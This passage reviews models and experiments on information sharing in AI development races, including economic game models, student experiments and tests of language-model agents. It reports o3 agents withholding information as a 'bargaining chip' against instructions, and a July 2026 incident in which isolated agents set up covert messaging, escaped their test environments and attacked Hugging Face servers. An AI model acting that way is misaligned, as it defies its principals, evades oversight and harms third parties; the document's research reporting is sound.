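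## Formal models of information in a technology race

If one developer can win a race outright, its rivals most want to know how close it is to winning. Researchers disagree about whether a race becomes safer when competitors know this about one another. The two models at the centre of the dispute compare competitors who know each other's capabilities with competitors who don't, and neither model includes a decision to disclose. This comparison bears mainly on the second claim, because it shows whether better-informed rivals act with more restraint.

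### When a close race becomes public

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

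A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team. The enmity *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *e* is 0.8 and two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.8. The weaker team could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. It would then get almost 0.3 on average, compared with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 if it let the leader win. So the leader has to cut its safety until overtaking no longer pays. If the leader's safety is *s* and its capability is ahead by Δ (delta), the weaker team can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when

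*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*) × *s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

Here *s* is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the leader wins but has an even chance of causing a disaster. A leader whose gap is at least as large as *e* can choose complete safety without losing the race, and two equally capable teams take no precautions.

If there are two teams and each knows only its own capability, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. The team with capability 1.5 now chooses 0.83, so secrecy cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 17 per cent. But secrecy makes other races more dangerous. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, a leader that knew both would choose complete safety, while a leader that knew only its own would choose 0.5.

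In the remaining case, the teams do not even know their own capabilities. Each team is cautious because it cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and it might win without doing so. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because the researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

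| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private when μ is high, meaning that ability matters more than corner-cutting. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, and the probability of this falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless if the teams are close together, and the probability of this falls only as 1/μ. Publishing is safer than keeping capabilities private if enmity and μ are both low.

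The teams would not all want the same arrangement. With *e* = 0.8 and μ = 2, the strongest possible team gets 1 under secrecy but only 0.8 on average if capabilities are public. The weakest possible team gets 0.11 under secrecy and 0.16 if capabilities are public. This counts against the first claim for capability information, since a leading team would rather nobody knew who was close behind.

### Races that involve luck

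Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their competitors are states, and a state that is ahead only has a better chance:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 6 and an 88 per cent chance when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

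Luck makes the biggest difference when two rivals know that they are equally capable. If both have safety *s* and one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so it gains *m*ε*es*/4 on average. But it also loses ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an average loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 2/(*me*). With *e* = 0.9, safety is 0.11 at *m* = 20, 0.37 at *m* = 6 and 0.74 at *m* = 3, compared with zero without luck.

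Secrecy does not become safer as quickly when luck matters more. Much of the danger under secrecy comes from states that know they are weak and cut corners in case their rival is stronger. A little luck hardly changes their incentives, and it lets them win more often. In an example with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. They conclude that public information is generally safer, except when enmity is high and a small lead nearly settles the race. They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that states that know neither side's capability take no more risk than states that know only their own.

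The dispute is therefore largely about how decisive a real race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise once developers know what to build. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and were spending heavily and in secret. On this view, publishing capabilities is more dangerous if AI developers can predict what a larger training run will achieve than if nobody knows which methods will work.

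Their other historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its weakness, and Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe it was strong. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 was a demonstration that nobody could doubt, and it sped up an American programme that was only four months behind.

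In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if several companies released powerful systems. This raises the risk regardless of what the competitors know, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution and the loser is usually less careful than the winner.

Some researchers at AI companies warn in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) that a developer might learn from a competitor's test results that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. They suggest that developers tell each other promptly when a model behaves in unintended ways, describe its training only in outline, and report a dangerous capability only once it has passed a high threshold.

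### Warnings, pledges and hidden progress

Unlike these two models, Ding's model lets a laboratory decide whether to disclose a danger. A warning may spur on a rival. In a numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories that find a danger warn the public, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. A larger reward for reporting brings more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could issue warnings.

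If laboratories can also report to defenders without the rival finding out, the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large, although it is still only 0.16 percentage points in this example. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings. Ding also shows that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings must make accidents less likely, even allowing for the rival's response. This supports the first claim for threat information, but the result is no longer guaranteed if laboratories also gain outside rewards such as publicity or subsidies.

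Capability information can also affect whether rivals accept a binding agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race of Armstrong and colleagues a pledge that the winner will give a share of its profits to good causes. Suppose the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1 both pledge half, and each values money given to good causes at 60 per cent of money it keeps. The loser is then better off than without the pledge, because it also values what the winner donates. Enmity in effect falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.64 and the other team's from 0.10 to 0.32.

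Both teams would therefore sign the pledge once they knew how close they were. A leader with a gap of 0.8 or more would refuse, because it is already completely safe and the pledge would only cost it money. Bova and colleagues find that making capabilities public often widens the range of pledges that firms would accept. This partly supports the second claim, but it assumes that the winner keeps its word, and they acknowledge that a company with such powerful technology might be able to obstruct the courts.

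In all of these models, the rivals race only once. If they can watch each other over time, information also lets a rival respond to a breach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms would like to keep pace with safety research together, but each sees the other's progress only when a new model is released.

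The length of this delay matters when the risk is moderate. Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's. The discount rate is 3, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and disasters arrive at rate 0.75 once a firm gets ahead of safety research. On Fudenberg and Koh's scale, a firm that keeps to the slower pace earns 0.40. A firm that secretly races earns 0.36 if its rival notices at once, but 0.44 if its rival never notices. Mutual restraint can therefore survive only if the delay is short enough. If the risk is much lower, restraint cannot survive even if rivals notice at once, and if the risk is high enough, restraint can survive any delay. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so openness does not guarantee restraint.

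### Paying a laggard to leave the race

A leader can also trade information for cooperation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when a leading state could get a lagging one to give up the race by sharing technology with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

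In the model, two states accumulate discoveries one at a time. In each period, either state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery could be the transformative one that ends the race, after which the winner collects a reward every period and the loser pays a cost. Ordinary discoveries also earn money, and the leader earns twice as much from a discovery that only it has as from one that both states have.

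Under the deal, the laggard stops all research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach the transformative discovery first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents, because the leader has already tested what it shares.

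In one example, research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and one discovery in ten is transformative. The winner gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4. A discovery earns 0.9 per period for a sole owner or 0.45 for each of two owners. A state's research causes each side an average of 0.25 in accident damage. Both states value the next period at 95 per cent of the current one. Stafford and Trager find that the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

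At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, since winning instead of losing is worth 5 in every later period. At a gap of three or more, the leader will not keep sharing its discoveries. Withholding one old discovery earns it an extra 0.45 per period forever, which is worth 8.55 today. If it is so far ahead that it cannot lose, the race that follows lowers its payoff by only about 6.4, through accidents the laggard causes and discoveries the laggard picks up slightly faster than the leader would have shared them. The leader therefore keeps the deal only if it could still lose the race.

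With lower stakes, where the loser loses 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse it. The upper limit on the gap also depends on how much ordinary discoveries earn. If they earn little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without compensation, or the leader shares to prevent accidents. If they earn a lot, the two will not agree at any gap.

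Sharing technology with the laggard can stop it from racing when paying it cash would not. A laggard that takes cash and stops research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and races while it still has a chance, so the leader has no reason to start paying. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

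This is the clearest formal case of sharing in exchange for restraint, but it supports only a narrow version of the second claim. The laggard holds back because the leader would otherwise withhold the next discovery, and past gifts have no effect on its willingness to cooperate. A leader that shared unconditionally would get nothing in return. Only the laggard holds back, while the leader continues towards the transformative discovery. The deal does not support the first claim either, because each transfer costs the leader money and benefits it only through what the laggard gives up. Two frontier developers that are nearly level would probably not make such a deal, because each would expect a good chance of winning.

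Cheating is the most obvious way the deal could break down. In some cases the laggard would gain from doing research in secret while still accepting technology, so the leader refuses to share at all. In others it wouldn't, because the transformative discovery is too far off or because an accident would do too much harm and expose the secret research. The leader could also hide its discoveries, so Stafford and Trager consider a fixed schedule for sharing, such as one old discovery every few periods. A run of bad luck can then leave the leader with nothing new to hand over. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the deal might collapse even though neither side cheated.

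Stafford and Trager give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as an example. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without these weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But the historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was such a bargain, noting that the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries that had not joined. Several studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one also found that joining the treaty made this less likely.

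## Experiments with people

The models in the last two sections assume that players work out their best strategy and expect others to do the same. Experiments can test whether people share when the models predict they will, and whether sharing then benefits them, which is the first claim.

*Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019) reports a game based on Stein's model of conversations between competitors, played by 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas. The students played in pairs as fund managers competing for investors' money. As in the model, player A started with an idea, each shared idea gave the other player a chance of thinking of the next, and the game ended when someone kept an idea to themselves or failed to think of one. The students then moved on to new, anonymous partners.

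A player who ends the game with *n* ideas earns 250 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) points from investors the two players do not compete for. If the rival has fewer ideas, *m*, the player also earns 150 × (0.75ᵐ − 0.75ⁿ) points from the investors they do compete for. A hundred points are worth a dollar. If A keeps the first idea, A earns $1.00 and B earns nothing. If A shares it and gets no reply, each earns about 63 cents. If B replies with a second idea and the game stops there, each earns $1.09.

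Ganglmair and colleagues ran four versions of the game, in which each player's chance of thinking of a new idea was either 50 or 90 per cent. In all four, sharing is at least as good as keeping the idea for a player who is certain the other will always share, but worse for a player who expects the other to keep everything. The game is therefore a kind of stag hunt. When both chances are 50 per cent, sharing does only as well as keeping the idea, and only if the partner always shares.

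| Chance of a new idea (A, B) | A players who shared the first idea | A's average estimate of the chance that B would share | Average earnings of A players who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90% | 89% | 77% | $1.65 |
| 50%, 90% | 81% | 62% | $1.23 |
| 90%, 50% | 63% | 49% | $0.97 |
| 50%, 50% | 59% | 56% | $0.85 |

The last column follows from the published averages, because every A player who kept the first idea earned exactly $1.00. Sharing paid well when B had a 90 per cent chance of a new idea. When B's chance was 50 per cent, sharing lost money on average, but about six in ten A players still shared. One reason for the loss is that B players did not always share in return. In the version with the lowest chances, only 60 per cent of B players who thought of a second idea shared it.

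### Ability and intention

A gets an idea back only if B thinks of one and is willing to share it. To separate ability from willingness, the experimenters set B's ability and told both players what it was. Before each decision, they asked A how likely B was to share a new idea if B had one.

A's decision to share the first idea depended more on A's estimate of B's willingness than on B's ability. A was 5.6 percentage points more likely to share when that estimate was 10 points higher, and 3.5 points more likely when B's ability was 10 points higher. A's own ability had a smaller effect, of about 1.4 points.

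A player who simply multiplied the two chances would behave differently. Suppose B has a 50 per cent chance of having a new idea (ability) and A thinks B would share it 83 per cent of the time (willingness). Ten more points of ability would raise A's chance of a reply by 8.3 points, while ten more points of willingness would raise it by only 5, so A should respond more to ability. Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that A instead responds more to willingness (5.4 points) than to ability (3.3 points) in this case.

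The experimenters conclude that an exchange benefits more from reliable members than from highly capable ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they controlled ability but only asked about intentions, and they did not pay students for accurate answers. A student who had already decided to keep an idea might have justified it by saying that B would do the same. But the link also appeared when they compared different decisions by the same student, so it does not arise only because trusting people share more. Each version ran in a single session of 24 to 28 students, so some differences between versions may come from who attended.

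The game gave students nothing else to cooperate on, so it does not test the second claim. It does show how an exchange affects trust, which is one way sharing might lead to wider cooperation. Students' estimates of their partner's willingness rose by about 1.5 points per round. For any given student the rise was only 0.4 points, which suggests that most of the increase came from trusting students staying in the game longer. Bad experiences had a larger effect. Among students who shared only some of the time, meeting a partner who kept an idea made them about 21 points less likely to share first in a later game with someone else.

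### When one player starts ahead

Stein's model predicts that a firm with too large a lead will not start a conversation. Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026), in *When Goliath Shares with David*, tested this with 118 students in the same laboratory. These included the group from the earlier experiment in which both players had a 90 per cent chance of a new idea. Players in the new groups had the same chance, but A started with two or three ideas and could start the conversation only by giving up the whole lead.

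When A players had three ideas, 95 per cent opened the exchange if B had two ideas, but only 64 per cent did if B had none. When A players had two ideas, about 80 per cent shared, whether B had one idea or none. These results fit the model, in which sharing stops being worthwhile somewhere between a lead of two and a lead of three. On the strictest statistical test, which treats each group of students as a single observation, the drop from 95 to 64 per cent has a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

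The 64 per cent who gave up a three-idea lead earned about $1.54, judging by the published averages, when they could have earned $1.68 by keeping their ideas. A players who gave up a one-idea lead earned about $1.57 instead of $1.20. So sharing raised the leader's earnings when the lead was small and lowered them when it was large, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model of firms that pool data.

Once an exchange had started, the size of the original lead no longer affected whether players continued. The exchanges that started despite a large lead were mostly opened by students who were inclined to share anyway, but Ganglmair and Holcomb found the same result after allowing for this. B was also no more likely to reciprocate when A had given up a larger lead. This is some evidence against the idea that a company can win trust by making a sacrifice, although the players were anonymous and could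 not explain themselves, so B may not have recognised the sacrifice.

Ganglmair and Holcomb recommend pilot projects and staged disclosure for partners that start far apart. The students in their experiment had neither option, so the results do not show that staged disclosure would have persuaded more leaders to share.

### A race with the scores on display

The sharing games have no winner, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied a race. Pairs of people recruited online played companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

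Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, always more for unsafe development than for safe. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, and reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose it. The loser faced no such risk, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a disaster hurts everyone.

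In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose safe development tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, that player wins outright with a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and gets about 99 points on average. If both always choose unsafe development, they tie again but average about 7 points each.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and used the decisions of 338 in their main analysis. Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people with a greater general appetite for risk would make more unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later,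 and examined the effects of the rival's moves and of being ahead or behind only after their predictions had failed.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the player's odds of doing the same more than doubled, for example from a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent.

The evidence on falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). But when a player had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest that being further ahead made them more likely to choose it again. Everyone also started level and moved at the same speeds, so a player could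 get ahead only by choosing unsafe development more often than the rival. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being behind from the effect of being more cautious.

The experiment also cannot show how learning where they stand affects competitors, because every player saw the same information. After each round, the screen showed both players' last moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. Measuring the effect of this information would require hiding it from some pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han do not claim that the link with the rival's last move is causal. If it is, showing competitors how others behave could spread either caution or recklessness, depending on what they see.

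Experiments on rankings in finance offer better evidence about standings. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when there was a ranking, even if their pay did not depend on it. Students took more risk only when their pay depended on their rank. The rankings were anonymous and private, as *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions* points out, so the professionals were not trying to avoid public embarrassment. In a follow-up with 330 professionals and 864 students, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019), in *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, found that publicly announcing the winners or losers made little further difference to how much risk professionals took.

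These participants were risking money on investments, not deciding whether to skip a safety test. Still, the results support Shevlane and colleagues' worry that a developer might take more risks if it learns it is behind. The results also suggest that sharing capability information confidentially would not remove the problem, since a private ranking was enough to change professionals' behavior.

### Students and companies

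Kirchler and colleagues found that rankings without money attached affected risk-taking among experienced people but not among students. This difference in how the two groups responded to the same information should limit confidence in the other experiments here.

The stakes were also tiny. An A player who shared the first idea gave up about 38 cents in the hope of a reply, and students left the sharing experiments with roughly $10 to $30. In two versions, sharing the first idea lost money on average, 3 cents in one and 15 cents in the other. Students may have been willing to pay that much to be friendly or to see what would happen next. A developer whose lead is worth billions has much less reason to be generous, so the fact that most students shared at a loss is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

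Other features of the games probably made sharing less likely than it would be between companies. The students did not know who their partners were, could not talk to them, and never had the same partner for more than one game. Researchers at rival companies often know each other and can build reputations over years. Their employers can also sign contracts that penalize a partner for taking information without sharing its own.

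The comparisons between versions of the sharing game are more useful than the overall rates of sharing. Players shared more when the partner was more likely to have something to offer, and less when they had a large lead to lose. Both results agree with Stein's model, where multiplying all the payoffs by a million would not change anyone's best choice. But the experimenters guaranteed the conditions that make sharing attractive in that model. A player who kept an idea could never receive another, and nobody could pass on a false one. Real companies must judge whether a competitor has anything to offer and whether what it sends is true.

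The sharing games concern know-how, and *h* is zero in them, as in Stein's model. An experiment on sharing jailbreaks or other threat information would need to make players lose money when an attack on a competitor succeeds, then test whether they warn competitors who have nothing to offer in return.

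## Experiments on whether AI agents share and whether communication helps them cooperate

Until 2021, researchers had reported only failures when they tried to get competing AI agents to learn to communicate by trial and error. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) succeeded by varying how far the agents' interests overlapped. In their game, one agent knew a target and sent a signal to another agent, which then chose a point. The two agents wanted the point to be in somewhat different places, and the signals carried more information when those places were closer together. In a negotiation game where an earlier attempt had failed, the agents communicated only after the researchers changed the rules so that both gained from communicating.

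Agents built on large language models already know how to communicate, so experimenters can test directly whether they will share.

### Help that costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed every reason an agent might have to withhold information. Ten copies of the same model play employees of one company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with different pieces of information, such as a department's budget, from a total of 100. An agent always has two tasks that each need four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request and send as many pieces, and submit as many finished tasks, as it likes.

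Sending information is free, and the sender keeps its copy. Only the agent that submits a task earns the $10,000 of imaginary revenue. In the first section's model, *k* and *h* are both zero. A selfish agent therefore has no direct reason to send or withhold information, and could gain from sending it only if the recipient later sent information in return. But the experimenters told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others, so an agent that followed these instructions would answer every request.

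If all of them did, an agent could request its missing pieces in one round and submit both tasks in the next. Ten agents each finishing two tasks every two rounds would complete 200. A simple program that played this way averaged 204, slightly more because the agents gradually accumulated pieces and needed to request fewer. Yadav and colleagues used that average as the ceiling and ran each of eight models five times.

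| Model | Normal game (% of ceiling) | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

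In the normal game, the models scored between 5.8 and 78.9 per cent of the ceiling. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's result and its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots (*r* = 0.16). But with only eight models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

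### Unwilling or unable

A low score could mean that agents refuse to help or that they fail to ask for what they need. To tell these apart, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. A low score suggests withholding when software makes all the requests, because an agent then only has to answer them and submit its tasks. It suggests inability when software answers all the requests, because the agent then only has to ask and submit.

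Gemini 2.5 Flash was much better at answering requests than at making them. It reached 86 per cent of the ceiling when it answered requests made by software, but 26 per cent when it made the requests and software answered. o3 was much better at making requests. It reached 95 per cent when software answered, so it clearly understood the job, but only 15 per cent when it had to answer requests itself.

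This method does not fully separate unwillingness to share from poor execution. When software made the requests, o3-mini fell from 50 per cent in the normal game to 17 per cent, and GPT-5-mini fell from 39 to 19. Unwillingness alone does not explain these drops. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece, and some agents may have coped badly with so many messages. In this version o3 also submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, compared with 100 per cent when software answered the requests, so some of its shortfall was due to poor execution.

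The private notes that agents wrote each round are better evidence that o3 withheld on purpose. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for statements about withholding or bargaining. Such statements appeared in 39 per cent of o3's notes and 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Others planned to send nothing until they had received what they wanted. The experimenters acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice instead of explaining it. But o3-mini, which also did badly when software made the requests, wrote about bargaining in only 0.1 per cent of its notes, which suggests that its problem was different from o3's.

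Here, sharing only in return for something just delayed deliveries that the sender could have made without losing anything, though the same policy is sensible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Paying the sender

Because senders gained nothing by default, the normal game does not test the first claim, that self-interest is enough to produce sharing. A version that paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task, does test it. The experimenters also tried two changes that left the payoffs alone. The first gave agents explicit rules to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks immediately. The second hid each agent's earnings from the others.

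| Model | Explicit rules | Bonus for sharing | Others' results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. It made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already answered most requests. This supports part of the first claim, since o3, the most reluctant model, shared much more when it was paid to. It does not show that agents benefit from sharing under ordinary conditions, because the experimenters funded the bonus. The bonus was also large relative to the value of a task. Each task needs four pieces, so senders could earn up to $4,000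 in total for helping another agent complete a task worth $10,000.

Even with the bonus, which made sharing in its own interest, o3 answered only 69 per cent of requests, up from 60. It earned nothing for duplicates, so it may have skipped some of them. It finished about half the maximum possible number of tasks. The explicit rules raised its output by 83 per cent with no bonus, so part of the original problem was that o3 did not turn a general instruction to cooperate into the obvious actions.

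Yadav and colleagues conclude that rules help models that are unable to cooperate and bonuses help models that are unwilling. Only o3 clearly fits this conclusion. They class GPT-5-mini as unwilling, yet it gained more from the rules than from the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose main fault was failing to ask, improved by only 21 per cent under rules that required it to ask.

Hiding other agents' results helped most of the weaker models, which might mean that seeing a table of earnings had made them compete. But this version also removed system notices and each agent's record of its own earlier thoughts, and any of these changes could have caused the improvement. GPT-4.1-mini had the largest percentage gain, but it started so low that it still completed only 25 tasks.

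The results were fairly similar in longer games. Over 30 rounds, o3 reached about 25 per cent of the ceiling and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 83 per cent. Doubling the number of agents hurt performance more, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which fell to about 20 per cent of a ceiling twice as high.

### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on their successors. Two studies of newer models are similar, but in one the agents lose something by helping, and in the other nobody tells them to share.

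In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave each of two agents a decision in which one option was secretly unsafe. Only the other agent could find out which option it was, and doing so meant paying a fee and giving up a reward of its own worth 0.35. In one version, a scripted partner always did its part, so the tested agent's help was certain to win the pair a reward worth 1 in total. Malenfant varied the fee and the agent's share of this reward. With a fee of 0.10, an agent that helps gives up 0.45, so helping benefits the pair whatever the agent's share, but benefits the agent only if its share is above 45 per cent.

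OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this arithmetic almost exactly, never helping when its share was just below the break-even point and always helping when it was just above. Other models were more generous. When helping meant a loss, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46 per cent of the time and its Fable 5 helped 98 per cent of the time. Both had correctly worked out which choice left them better off. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

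Fable 5 was less generous when Malenfant replaced the scripted partner with a second copy of the model. It sought out the other agent's unsafe option only 6 per cent of the time at a fee of 0.15, and no pair succeeded at any fee. Fable 5 may have been willing to help only when it could be sure the help would be useful. Sol counted only its own share of the benefit, consistent with the assumption behind the first claim.

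Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of a model a set of unknown mathematical functions and scored each copy on how well it predicted their outputs. Each agent could test only a few inputs. With eight tests each per function, five agents working on the same functions would have 40 results per function if they pooled them. The agents knew about a message board, but their instructions did not mention other agents or ask them to cooperate.

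Of the 13 models, the better performers generally posted more. GPT-6 Astra averaged 35 messages per run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol 28. Exceptions included three of Anthropic's Claude models, which posted nothing. Access to the board raised Argon's average score from 0.63 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average output earns 0.5. Sol and Astra each gained about 0.1, and the other models gained little.

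Argon's agents seem to have done best because they began cooperating early. In one run, an agent asked the others to wait to run their tests until it had shared its first results, and they then divided up the remaining work. In a matching run, Astra's agents didn't compare results until they had only one test left for each function. Fable 5.1's agents mostly posted a summary after finishing, and often nobody read it.

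Like the students in the idea-sharing games, these agents shared more when others had something to offer. In runs with 16 tests per function, Sol's agents posted about the same number of messages before reading any, whether or not their functions matched. After reading one, they posted another 32 per run if all the functions matched and 8 if none did. With 32 tests each, the agents could manage alone, and the benefit of the board largely disappeared.

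These gains are averages for the whole group. They show that agents able to exchange information do better than isolated ones, but not that posting benefits the agent that posts. An agent that read everything and posted nothing might have scored just as well. The agents were also copies of one model with no competing interests, so posting could not help a rival.

Eichhorn and colleagues designed the study after an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during tests found a way to leave each other messages, at first to ask for help. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some formed teams. Together they found a way out of their test environments, and about 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not want this cooperation. The agents did share information before they cooperated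 on something else, as the second claim predicts, but many of them had the same task and might have worked together anyway.

### Promises before a stag hunt

In most experiments on whether communication makes agents cooperate, the agents make promises about what they will do in a game and then play it. They do not first exchange know-how or warnings and then face a separate decision, so the results are only indirect evidence for or against the second claim.

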